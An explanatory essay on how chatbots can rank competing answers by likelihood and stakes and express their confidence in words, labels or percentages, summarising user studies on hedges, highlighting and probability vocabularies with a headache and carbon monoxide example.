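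Graders also need to recognise both orders. If a chatbot puts the leak first, a grader who compares the first item with the eventual cause will mark it wrong 98% of the time. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) avoids this by judging a list on the evidence available when the model wrote it. *ClinDEF* (2025), another set of tests for medical models, awards full marks to a list that ranks diagnoses by probability, gives reasons and includes the "highly lethal but treatable" ones. A list that leaves out the most dangerous diagnosis for the symptoms, such as bleeding around the brain for a headache, gets no marks for that part of the score. A developer who trained a chatbot on such a score would have a reason to keep the leak on its list.

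### Showing priority in plain text

A chatbot can show both likelihood and importance without any special display. The headache reply could read:

> **Check for a carbon monoxide leak first.** This is unlikely, but it can kill. If anyone else at home is ill, or you feel better outdoors, leave the house and call the gas emergency service from outside. The most likely cause is dehydration, especially if you have been drinking little. Poor sleep is the next most likely. See a doctor if the headaches get worse or last more than another week.

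It opens with what the user should do. MITRE's *Put the most important information or most common answer first or last*, design guidance for chatbots, likewise recommends a one-sentence summary first, then the evidence, the context and any steps to take. But the title treats the most important information and the most common answer as interchangeable, and MITRE tells designers to check that the most common answer comes first or last. For the headache, that would put dehydration first or last. MITRE's sample reply about a tax return also opens with "You'll have your tax return in three weeks" and says only later that the timing isn't guaranteed. A reader who stops after the first sentence misses that doubt, so a doubt that could change what the user does belongs in the same sentence as the claim.

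The reasons matter as much as the order. "Unlikely, but it can kill" explains why an unlikely cause comes first, and "if you have been drinking little" lets users adjust the ranking to their own case. The final line is what doctors call safety netting. In *Identifying safe care processes when GPs work in or alongside emergency departments*, family doctors described ruling out serious disease first and then telling patients which changes mean they should come back. One sentence about worsening headaches covers many rare dangers that don't warrant separate warnings.

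The leak also gets more words than the other causes. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers trusted longer explanations more, whether or not the answers were right, so the chatbot should use the extra words to tell the user what to check, not to argue that a leak is the cause. Bold type appears only once, so it still stands out.

The answer now leaves out caffeine withdrawal. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) calculates that each additional item makes a reply harder to check. Suppose a text is equally likely to contain no false claims or exactly two, and a reader checks some of the claims at random and finds nothing wrong. To be 80% sure that the text has no false claims, the reader must check 5 claims out of 10, but 40 out of 80. Leaving out weak items reduces this work, and is worthwhile provided the writer chooses them by expected loss. Of the four causes, omitting caffeine withdrawal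 has an expected loss of 0.15 units, while omitting the leak has an expected loss of 20.

### Which claims in a long response to check first

In a long response, the reader has to decide which claims to check. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, built a system that ranks those claims. They first asked 12 daily users of language models to read three AI-written texts each: a biography, an account of a historical event and an explanation of a scientific topic. The readers recognised the topics but knew few details. They highlighted whatever seemed doubtful and said what they would do about it.

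The readers doubted single words, whole sentences, long passages and relations between statements. One asked how something observed in 1054 could have been "first detected" in 1968. They were suspicious of exact dates and names, and also of vague explanations. They would look up a precise fact, ask the model to expand on a vague one, and regenerate or abandon a passage that was doubtful throughout. They ignored some doubts when the point was unimportant or hard to check. They wanted the system to put the passages most worth checking first, hide details until asked, and let them adjust how much it showed.

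U-Lens highlights doubtful passages in the response and lists them in a side panel, with the highest priority at the top. Selecting one opens a card that explains what might be wrong and suggests an action, such as searching the web, comparing another model's answer or putting off a decision. To find passages, the system uses grammatical rules and a language model. It then scores each word, sentence or longer passage as

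priority = 1 − estimated probability that the claim is supported

The estimate comes from a small statistical model that uses six signals, including the length of the passage and how uncertain the chatbot was about its tokens. GPT-5.4 labelled 7,059 passages from 150 responses using web searches, and Mei and colleagues trained the statistical model on 120 of those responses. On the other 30, the statistical model separated supported from unsupported passages moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.73 overall and 0.65 for whole sentences. Because training gave extra weight to the rarer unsupported passages, the score overstates the chance of error, but it can still rank passages usefully. Possible contradictions between two statements appear on the same list but are scored differently, by the language model's confidence that it has found a contradiction.

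Users of U-Lens can set how much they know about the subject, how much detail they want and the score below which it hides a passage, but they cannot say what depends on each claim. U-Lens therefore ranks by doubt alone, although its first 12 readers had also considered importance. The table uses invented numbers to show how much this could matter on a page of advice about headaches.

| Claim | Chance it is wrong | Harm if wrong | Place by doubt | Expected loss | Place by expected loss |
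|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The year a doctor first described migraine | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| How much water to drink each day | 0.20 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| The maximum daily dose of a painkiller | 0.05 | 500 | 3 | 25 | 1 |

Ranking by doubt reverses the order, and a user who hid every passage with a score below 0.1 would never see the dose.

*Which reported inputs govern molecular docking reproducibility?* (2026) proposes a fuller formula for deciding which scientific results to re-run. It multiplies uncertainty, impact and risk, then divides by the cost of checking. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a result will hold up. This is highest when p is 0.5 and low when a result is almost certainly wrong, since checking such a result would tell the researcher little. A chatbot would need to treat such a claim differently, because its reader still needs to know that the claim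 is wrong. The formula remains a proposal because nobody can yet supply the calibrated probabilities it needs.

### Did U-Lens help?

Mei and colleagues compared U-Lens with a simpler display that labelled each sentence's support as low, medium or high. Both displays used the same statistical model. The 18 participants, aged 18 to 26, used each display once, on different texts. They had to prepare an AI-written text for a teammate and could check only five statements. Their options included opening a Wikipedia page, asking a model and postponing judgement.

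| Measure (average) | U-Lens | Support labels |
|---|---|---|
| Total time | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Time per check, from choosing an action to saving | 2.65 minutes | 3.52 minutes |
| Checks, out of five, spent on statements without errors | 0.13 | 1.75 |
| Correct judgements about the checked statements | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the note to the teammate (0 to 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 |
| Mental demand (1 to 7, lower is better) | 3.94 | 5.56 |

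All the differences were statistically significant except the one in correct judgements. U-Lens helped people find errors to check but did not reliably improve their judgements.

The near absence of wasted checks is surprising for a score with an AUROC of 0.73. Mei and colleagues had excluded texts that were nearly flawless or mostly wrong, so U-Lens could do worse on ordinary replies. Unlike the labels, U-Lens also explained the possible error and suggested what to do, and it picked out smaller pieces of text than they did, so we can't tell from the comparison how much the ranking contributed. In interviews, 16 of the 18 participants said that the list, scores or highlights helped them decide where to look. The first passage they opened was on average about fifth on the list, so they did not simply start at the top.

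The experiment measured how well people used their five checks, not how many errors remained in the text. It therefore did not measure the main risk of a ranked list, that readers stop looking elsewhere. One participant said of an unmarked sentence containing an error that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six worried that moving between marked passages had fragmented their reading or weakened their grasp of the whole text. Another participant said U-Lens made extra work for him because he felt he had to check whether it had missed something he cared about.

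### Whose stakes?

The harm of 1,000 for a missed leak was a choice, and different people would reasonably choose differently. Djulbegovic and colleagues include this in the threshold by adding a weight for how much a patient minds the harm of treatment compared with the harm of the disease:

threshold = weight × harm of treatment / (share of disease harm prevented × harm of disease)

Suppose a treatment causes serious harm to 1% of patients and halves a 20% risk of serious harm from the disease. For a patient who minds both harms equally, treatment is worthwhile if the probability of disease is above 0.01 / (0.5 × 0.20), or 10%. For a patient who minds the treatment's harm three times as much, the threshold is 30%. If the probability of disease is 20%, the first patient should accept treatment and the second should refuse it, even though they agree on the facts. *Decision-making in the diagnosis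 of tuberculous meningitis* reports that doctors have no settled way of finding such thresholds.

A chatbot usually knows much less than a doctor about the person asking. A user in an all-electric flat, with no garage or fuel-burning appliance nearby, has almost no risk of a leak. A user who sleeps beside an old gas boiler has a much higher risk, and missing a leak would do more harm if a baby sleeps there too. The details users do offer can mislead. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added a remark from friends or family that played down the symptoms, ChatGPT Health changed its advice in 13.3% of borderline cases, compared with 3.3% without such a remark. Just over half of all the changes were towards less urgent care.

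The ranking also affects what users do, because a wrong answer listed first can mislead them even when a right one follows. One participant in Mei and colleagues' study felt that part of his thinking "had been handed over" to the system. A developer who feared lawsuits over missed emergencies might give emergencies more weight than users would, and send many people to hospital unnecessarily. Since the answers must appear in some order, the practical question is how to let users influence it.

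**Asking the user** is best when a single reply could change the order. If the user says that nothing in or near the home burns fuel, the chance of a leak might fall to 0.0001 and its score to 0.1, below all three harmless causes. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' test, 60% of the free-text answers to the emergencies made the level of urgency depend on something the patient was asked to check or report. Questions take time, and some users will leave before answering, so a chatbot should give an urgent warning without waiting for a reply.

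Stating the assumption avoids the delay. "If you have a gas boiler or a stove, check for carbon monoxide first" gives the right order for households with and without these appliances. This works for one or two conditions, but a reply with eight leaves the user to rank the answers. The user also has to know which facts are relevant, and may not realise that a boiler in the flat below can matter.

**Adjustable ranking** suits people who regularly check long texts and know how serious an error would be. A lawyer could put claims about deadlines first, and a nurse claims about doses. U-Lens lets users adjust only the cut-off, and Mei and colleagues list adjustable ranking criteria as future work. Anyone who leaves the settings alone still gets the developer's priorities. A control that hides unlikely items can also hide a serious one, such as a leak. A safer control would let users shorten the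 list of likely causes without removing the items marked "check first".

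## Should confidence be given in words, labels or percentages?

A chatbot that tells the user to check for a leak first, even though a leak is unlikely, still has to say how unlikely it is. It can use a word, a label such as "low confidence" or a percentage. Intelligence officers and climate scientists faced the same choice long before chatbots, and they found that readers often understand a word quite differently from how the writer meant it.

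### What "likely" means to different people

In March 1951, American intelligence officers told policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he had meant odds of about 65:35 in favour of an attack, but a senior State Department official had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. When Kent asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording, their odds ranged from about 20:80 to 80:20.

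Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, tried to give expressions of likelihood fixed meanings. They first chose 11 phrases and gave each its own odds, but the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. They then started from the numbers and settled on five bands, including "probable" for 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certainly not" for 7%, give or take 5. Kent wanted to keep "possible", with no modifier, for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", resisted the scheme, and one accused him of giving language a bogus precision. Kent conceded that many readers are "poets" too, so a writer can choose words carefully and still not get the meaning across.

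Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, asked 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers what odds they attached to phrases that express likelihood. The table shows the most common answer for each phrase and the share of people whose answer was within 10 percentage points of it.

| Phrase | Analysts: most frequent | Analysts: within 10 points | Policy officers: most frequent | Policy officers: within 10 points |
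|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% | 90% | 94% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% | 70% | 86% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% | 20% | 79% |
| Might | 50% | 66% | 50% | 59% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% | 50% | 51% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% | 70% | 55% |

People agreed fairly well on what "probably" and "unlikely" mean, but not on "might" and "possibly", which are common hedges in chatbots' replies. A user who takes "it might be a carbon monoxide leak" to mean 50% overestimates the chance, 2% in the invented example, by a factor of 25. If the chatbot writes "might" beside all four causes, that user's probabilities add up to 200%, although only one cause can be the main one.

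Wark's respondents read and wrote such phrases for a living. The research review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that people in general are each fairly consistent in how they read a word like "likely" but differ a good deal from one another. One person may take it to mean at least 50%, and another at least 75%.

### Official scales, and whether readers follow them

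Several organisations now define the words they use for probability. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out seven terms for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science. *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, also has seven bands. But the same word can cover different ranges. "Likely" means 66–100% to the IPCC and 55–80% to US intelligence analysts, while *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* gives 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) and 60–90% for NATO. An 85% chance is therefore "very likely" on the US intelligence scale and "likely" on the other three.

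Writers don't always keep to the scales. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst argues that seven bands are too many and recalls that only a tiny share of the thousands of assessments he wrote and edited used them. A chatbot would have less trouble, because software can look up the right word for a probability every time.

Getting readers to follow a scale is hard. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, Budescu, Broomell and Por tested how people read sentences from IPCC reports. Some participants saw only the words, some could also consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely (90% chance or greater)". According to EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, the table helped only slightly, and putting the numbers beside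 the words worked better.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues repeated the test with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. According to Fordham University's account, most participants took "very likely" to mean about 70%, and only a small minority read it as the IPCC intends, above 90%. Adding the numbers to the most extreme terms doubled the share of people who read them as defined, but that share was small to begin with, so many readers may still have been wrong.

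Across these experiments, people took high-probability words to mean a lower probability than intended, and low-probability words to mean a higher one. Someone who sees only "very unlikely" beside the leak will probably think its probability is higher than 2%. The experiments measured whether people understood the intended probability, which is easier when the number is given, but did not test whether they then made better decisions.

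### Do chatbots use the words as people do?

A language model learns these words from people who disagree about what they mean, so its "likely" has no fixed meaning either. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a way to compare models with readers. A model wrote 50 versions of the same answer to a question, ten at each of five levels from high confidence to refusing to answer, and people then annotated them. The annotations are necessary because a sentence written to express moderate confidence may sound much more or much less confident to a reader.

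Zhou and colleagues measured how often people would rely on an answer introduced by a given phrase. The chat models they tested hedged most often with "I'm not sure" and next most often with "I'm not entirely sure". When "maybe it's" was added, people relied on the answer 4% of the time after "I'm not sure" and 8% of the time after "I'm not entirely sure". If a model uses "I'm not sure" for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, nearly all its readers will discard that answer. OpenAI's 2025 guidance kept "I'm not sure" for cases where the model had no leading guess, which better matches how people responded to the phrase.

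People relied on "It's most likely" as often as on "I am sure it's" (84% of the time), although only the first expresses doubt. They relied on "I'm pretty certain" 80% of the time but on "I'm pretty sure" only 52%. The percentages move in steps of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small gaps mean little. But the 28-point gap between the two "pretty" phrases, which most writers would treat as synonyms, is a problem for any chatbot that can express confidence only in words.

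A developer can define what each confidence word means. In Kumaran and colleagues' tests, each of the ten grades from "No chance" to "Almost certain" stood for a range of 10 percentage points. A chatbot could show that range beside the word, though the range would be only as accurate as the model's choice of grade.

### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hedges change what people do. In the study, 404 people in the United States answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot and chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong.

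One group saw the answers without hedges. Two other groups saw answers of which half, chosen at random, began with a hedge. The hedges were in the first person for one of these groups, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". A fourth group had no AI.

| Measure | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
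|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer matched the AI's | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Final answer correct | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Confidence in the AI's answers (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66 | 3.80 | |
| Willingness to use the AI (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | |

The first-person group differed significantly from the group without hedges on all four measures, while the impersonal group did not differ significantly on any. Hedging reduced overreliance but did not remove it, since the people without AI still gave the most correct answers. That is partly because the AI was right only half the time on yes-or-no questions, which is no better than chance.

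Impersonal hedges produced a larger gap in agreement between plain and hedged answers, although the comparison between groups suggests that first-person hedges work better. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 84.7% of the plain answers and 70.9% of the hedged ones, a significant difference. For first-person hedges the figures were 79.5% and 73.4%, and the difference was not significant. First-person hedges may have made people warier of the whole system, including its plain answers. Consistent with this, 20.7% of the first-person group attributed the uncertainty to the AI's own limitations, compared with 7.4% of the impersonal group, who more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question.

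Making people warier of every answer is useful when a system is wrong half the time. But a reader choosing among several answers needs to know which ones are doubtful, and the impersonal wording may convey that at least as well. Kim and colleagues did not compare the two kinds of hedge on this.

They also did an exploratory analysis that separated the questions the AI got right from those it got wrong. The table shows how often participants' own answers were correct.

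| Hedge | AI right, answer plain | AI right, answer hedged | AI wrong, answer plain | AI wrong, answer hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person | 92.2% | 89.2% | 43.6% | 52.0% |
| Impersonal | 94.8% | 83.1% | 32.8% | 48.0% |

Both hedges helped people resist wrong answers but also led some to reject right ones, so whether a hedge improves people's accuracy depends on how often the hedged answers are right. At these rates, the impersonal hedge improves accuracy only if fewer than about 57% of the answers it introduces are right, and the first-person hedge only if fewer than about 74% are. Hedging answers that are 90% likely to be right would make readers less accurate.

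In later work, Steyvers and colleagues also found that wording affects readers, whose confidence rose and fell with how sure the model's explanation sounded. Based on Kim and colleagues' experiment, Microsoft's design guidance page *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person hedges. It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users. One of its sample phrases is "I am 60% confident that", but none of the hedges in the experiment contained a number.

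### What readers take "confidence" to mean

Adding a number doesn't help if readers disagree about what it measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Greta Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 about mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. Some showed confidence as a label (high or low), some as a percentage (85% or 30%), and some as a phrase such as "reliable sources agree".

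The interviewees understood "confidence" in at least four ways:

- the chance that the response is correct
- the share of the response that is accurate
- how far the response follows the source it cites
- a sign that the system has already checked the answer

How people interpret "85% confident" affects what they do with the answer. Someone who takes it as the chance of being right expects about one in seven such answers to be wrong. Someone who takes it as a report that the answer has already been checked has no reason to check again, as one interviewee said about high confidence. Taking it as a measure of how faithfully the response follows its source is also risky, because the source may be bad.

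Most interviewees preferred percentages to labels because they seemed more exact, especially for health questions. Others found percentages vague because nothing explained how the system had arrived at them. Several also wanted sources, and used the stated confidence mainly to decide how much checking to do themselves.

Experts have the same trouble with the word "confidence". The IPCC defines it separately from likelihood, as a measure of how good the evidence is and how well it agrees, on a scale from "very low" to "very high". Mastrandrea and colleagues state that nobody should read it as a probability. Even so, *Confident likely or both* reports criticism that IPCC authors have applied the terms inconsistently and that the differences between the scales remain unclear. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. The National Intelligence University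 notes that the flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes contained unexplained confidence statements.

In the headache example, a chatbot might have excellent evidence that carbon monoxide leaks cause about 2% of such headaches. An IPCC author would call this high confidence in a low likelihood. If the chatbot's list instead said "Carbon monoxide leak: low confidence", that could mean either that a leak is unlikely or that the chatbot has little idea how likely it is. The second meaning would be a much stronger reason to check for a leak.

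### An experiment with 5,151 people

Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. For health and medical advice, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident, compared with 59% for everyday needs such as recipes. Yet one of their least common ways of checking an answer was to ask the chatbot how confident it was. Far more looked things up online or read the sources the chatbot gave.

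For the experiment, the researchers recruited 5,151 more American users. Each saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with no indicator or one of five: a small confidence label, the same label in a prominent bubble, a percentage, icons for the sources, or source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence. Participants rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the answer was right.

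Among people who saw some mark of confidence, those shown a high one rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale, and those shown a low one rated it at 3.62, a gap of about a sixth of a standard deviation. The gap between ratings of right and wrong answers was almost exactly the same (3.77 against 3.62), so the mark and the answer's correctness had similarly small effects on ratings.

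The type of indicator also mattered little. Before people learned whether the answer was right, they trusted the chatbot most with a plain confidence label and least with a percentage, with source icons in between. These differences were small, and they disappeared once people found out. Most interviewees had preferred percentages, but people may have trusted them less because "85%" makes the 15% chance of error explicit, while "high confidence" leaves readers to guess the size of the doubt. If so, the lower trust isn't a fault.

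Average trust fell by 1.42 points when an answer proved wrong and rose by 0.45 when it proved right. The researchers report that it fell most after wrong answers marked as high confidence, which may be partly because people who had seen a high mark had more trust to lose. Warren and colleagues suggest that developers should prefer cautious marks, since people mind a confident mistake more than a hesitant right answer. A chatbot that always understated its confidence would anger users somewhat less, but they would have no better idea which answers to doubt and would reject more of the right ones.

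The researchers also conclude that confidence indicators had less effect on medical questions. Medical answers got lower ratings throughout, but the tests showed no reliable evidence that the indicators' effect on perceived accuracy varied by topic.

### What one screenshot can show

The small effects are good evidence that a single confidence mark, seen once, barely changes a first impression. They are weaker evidence about marks in general, partly because participants had nothing to compare the mark with. A person who sees only "30%" has to judge from memory whether that is low for a chatbot, whereas people in Kim and colleagues' experiment saw hedged and plain answers in turn and could compare them.

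Participants also had no chance to learn whether the marks were reliable. Warren and colleagues attached high and low confidence to right and wrong answers alike, so the marks were unreliable and participants lost nothing by ignoring them. In daily use, a person might come to depend on marks that proved accurate and stop noticing ones that didn't. Finally, participants didn't have to act on the answer. Someone deciding whether to take the drug might look at "30%" longer than someone filling in a rating scale.

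### Words and numbers in a list

In a list, readers can compare the marks side by side, which they couldn't do in the screenshots. A list also shows the weakness of words. The table translates the invented probabilities for the four headache causes into the two official vocabularies.

| Cause | Chance that it is the main cause | IPCC term | US intelligence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dehydration | 50% | About as likely as not | Roughly even chance |
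| Poor sleep | 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Caffeine withdrawal | 15% | Unlikely | Very unlikely |
| Carbon monoxide leak | 2% | Very unlikely | Almost no chance |

The IPCC's terms don't show that poor sleep is twice as likely as caffeine withdrawal. On both scales, three of the four causes sound dismissible, although together they account for nearly half of cases, and "almost no chance" is a dangerous way to describe a leak. Labels of high or low confidence would be even worse, because at least three of the causes would be labelled "low". These vocabularies suit a single forecast, where "unlikely" means less likely than not, but when several answers compete, even the second most likely one usually has a less than even chance of being right.

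Comparative words avoid some of this. "Most likely", "next most likely" and "much less likely" give the order without needing definitions, and they stay true as long as the ranking is right, even if the probabilities are somewhat off. But they only roughly show how much more likely one answer is than another, and the stakes may affect how readers interpret them. *Verbal probabilities* reports that people read ambiguous words differently depending on how severe the consequences are, so "unlikely" may suggest one probability for a leak and another for caffeine withdrawal.

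Percentages show how much more likely one answer is than another. A reader can see that dehydration is well ahead but far from certain, and that the four figures leave 3% for something else. But percentages can look more precise than they are, which *Verbal probabilities* gives as a reason why many organisations still prefer words. If two answers show 45% and 40% because the model gave them in nine and eight of 20 sampled replies, the five-point lead comes from a single reply and means almost nothing. Rounding helps for the likelier causes, but rounding to the nearest ten would turn the leak's 2% into zero. Unlikely causes with serious consequences need finer figures, or a phrase such as "about 1 in 50".

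Budescu's results favour using both. The number should also come with a statement of what it measures, because "poor sleep: 30%" could mean that poor sleep causes 30% of the user's pain. A version of the list might read:

> How likely each is to be the main cause:
>
> - **Carbon monoxide leak:** very unlikely (about 2%), but check for it first because it can kill
> - Dehydration: the most likely (about 50%)
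> - Poor sleep: the next most likely (about 30%)
> - Caffeine withdrawal: less likely (about 15%)

This format makes sense only if the system's probabilities have been accurate on similar questions. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell IPCC authors to describe the evidence when they can't support a likelihood, and not to use "about as likely as not" to mean that they don't know. A chatbot without tested probabilities can likewise rank the causes, explain the ranking and say plainly that it doesn't know how likely each one is.

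Neither Kim and colleagues nor Warren and colleagues tested a list of rival answers. Researchers could show people the same four causes with likelihoods given in words, percentages or both, then ask which cause is most likely, how much more likely it is than the next, and what they would do first. The last question matters most, because a reader could understand that a serious cause has a 2% chance and still do nothing about it.

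## Where in an answer should uncertainty be marked?

A chatbot can mark doubt on a whole reply, on each answer or claim, on the links between steps of reasoning, or on single words. A single mark could show that a page of twenty independent claims, each with a probability of 0.95, has about a 36% chance of being entirely true. A second page, with nineteen claims at 0.99 and one at 0.43, would have about the same chance. Only marks on each claim would show the reader which claim on the second page badly needs checking.

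A chatbot may need to mark inferences separately from statements, because a conclusion can be doubtful even when every statement before it is sound. For example, "You drank little yesterday" and "dehydration causes headaches" may both be certain, while "so dehydration caused this headache" is not. A chatbot could also mark a single word, such as the number in a sentence about a dose. Marking smaller pieces of text makes the doubtful part easier to find but can give the reader more marks to interpret.

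### The same answers marked at three levels

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three of these levels. Their 192 participants lived in the United States, nearly all had a degree, and none worked in medicine. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of replies that GPT-4o mini had written in advance, four right and four wrong. They could open links in the reply or search Google in a panel beside it. One group of 48 saw plain replies. Three other groups of 48 saw the same text with marks on:

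- the whole response, as a bar showing one uncertainty figure stated by the model
- the links in the reasoning, as a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own stated figure
- single words, as red shading that was darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Asterisks in the table show significant differences from the plain replies.

| Measure | No marks | Whole response | Reasoning links | Single words |
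|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.58 | 3.50 | 3.44 | 3.62 |

People also checked less when they saw the reasoning diagram. They opened links on 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for plain replies, and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. The other two displays did not significantly reduce checking. No display changed how long people took or how much they said they trusted the system. The researchers did not measure mental effort separately, but some participants called the shaded words an "attention guide" and others called them "visual noise".

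Shading raised agreement with the AI even though it marked doubt. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that word-level marks give local reassurance, which would make sense if people took the unshaded words as safe. Agreement rose by about the same amount whether the AI was right (82.7% to 88.6%) or wrong (51.7% to 57.3%), so the shading did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Accuracy stayed level only because half the replies were wrong. If the AI had been right 80% of the time, the same shifts would have raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points.

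The drop in checking is harder to judge. If people check less and do no worse, the diagram has saved them work, but checking did little good on these questions. One participant who described verifying carefully got only half of them right. Fewer searches would probably mean more mistakes on questions that a quick search would settle, such as a maximum dose. The researchers suspect that people used the diagram in place of outside evidence, although its figures came from the same model as the reply and may have been overconfident.

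The experiment can't isolate the effect of where the marks were, because the three displays also differed in visual design and in how they measured uncertainty. The word shading used token probabilities, while the other two used figures the model generated as text. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each level needs its own method in practice. They also made about 30 comparisons with the plain replies, of which one or two would be expected to be significant by chance. They found six, so some of the effects are probably real, but the rise in agreement needs to be replicated before anyone bases a design on it.

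### Which words deserve a highlight?

The value of marking words depends heavily on how the software chooses them. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), 30 programmers at a technology company each corrected three short programs that Codex, an OpenAI model, had written with mistakes. One program had no highlights. In another, the researchers highlighted tokens that Codex had given a probability below about 0.69. In the third, they highlighted tokens that at least four of six other programmers had changed when correcting the same code. Both methods highlighted about 200 characters in total across the three programs.

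| Measure (average) | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task, with a limit of 10 | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Characters added | 148.9 | 122.4 | 92.2 |
| Tests the corrected code passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted tokens the programmers changed | – | 26.1% | 64.7% |

Programmers were significantly faster with likely edits highlighted than with low-probability tokens highlighted, and they added significantly less code than with no highlights. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance. Programmers tended to change the likely-edit tokens even without highlights, but only 46.5% of them. Highlighting low-probability tokens made almost no difference, raising the share of those tokens that programmers changed from 23.2% to 26.1%.

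A word often has a low probability only because the model had several good options, such as names for a new variable. Shading "dehydration" in the headache reply would suggest doubt about the cause, when the model might only have been choosing between that word and "not drinking enough water". Shading low-probability words also leaves a mistake unmarked if the model gave it a high probability.

The highlights on likely edits were based on corrections people had already made to the same three programs, so they show the best that such a tool could do. A real product would have to predict edits to new code. Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that coding assistants already record which suggestions programmers change, but those records don't include mistakes that everyone overlooks.

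### Colour the doubtful text, or remove it?

Marking uncertainty by phrase is a compromise between marking single words and marking whole replies. *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Dugan and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which 104 employees of a technology company judged six ways of marking an answer about Beyoncé's films. The researchers wrote the answer themselves, made about half of it wrong, and gave each part an accurate factuality score. They tested three styles, each applied by word and by phrase: colouring everything on a scale from red to green, colouring only the parts with low scores, and printing the scores as numbers.

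Participants liked full colouring best, and 53% preferred marking phrases while 27% preferred marking words. All six designs raised trust in the system, from 2.63 on a seven-point scale to between 3.21 and 3.62. Although half of the answer was wrong, a system that correctly flags its own errors does deserve more trust. People who had first rated the answer as accurate trusted the system less once they saw the colours, and the rest trusted it more. Do and colleagues interpret this as calibration, though high and low ratings also tend to move towards the average when people rate again. Nobody had to act on the answer, so the experiment does not show which designs help people.

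Some programmers in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study asked why an AI would show text that it expected to be wrong. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) tested hiding such text instead. The 148 participants, also company employees, played journalists using AI-written biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong. After each biography, they judged whether one statement about the person was correct, and they could consult Wikipedia.

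| Version of the biography | Correct judgements | Belief that the system is trustworthy (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 78% | 3.22 |
| Doubtful text highlighted in orange | 66% | 3.23 |
| Reliable text highlighted in blue | 78% | 3.31 |
| Doubtful text replaced by "[..]" | 86% | 3.87 |
| Doubtful text made vaguer | 90% | 3.87 |

Participants made significantly more correct judgements when doubtful text was removed or made vaguer than when it was highlighted in orange. Accuracy did not differ significantly between highlighted and plain text. This is a poor result for highlighting, because human annotators had labelled every fact, so participants would have been right nearly every time if they had treated orange text as false and everything else as true. They either did not understand the colour or did not act on it.

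Perfect labels also make the versions that hide text look better than they would in practice. With ordinary estimates, the software would delete some true facts, and the reader could not recover them. Hiding is worst for a list of rival answers, where it could remove an unlikely but serious one such as the carbon monoxide leak. Do and Geyer say their findings do not apply to high-stakes decisions that need human checking.

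### When fewer accepted errors cost too many right answers

Highlights, like hedges, may lead people to reject good answers along with bad ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson measured how often people did each in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They asked 400 people to answer two hard reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. One group saw plain advice. The others saw the advice with a standing disclaimer, with low-probability words in red or pink, or with the answer implied but not stated.

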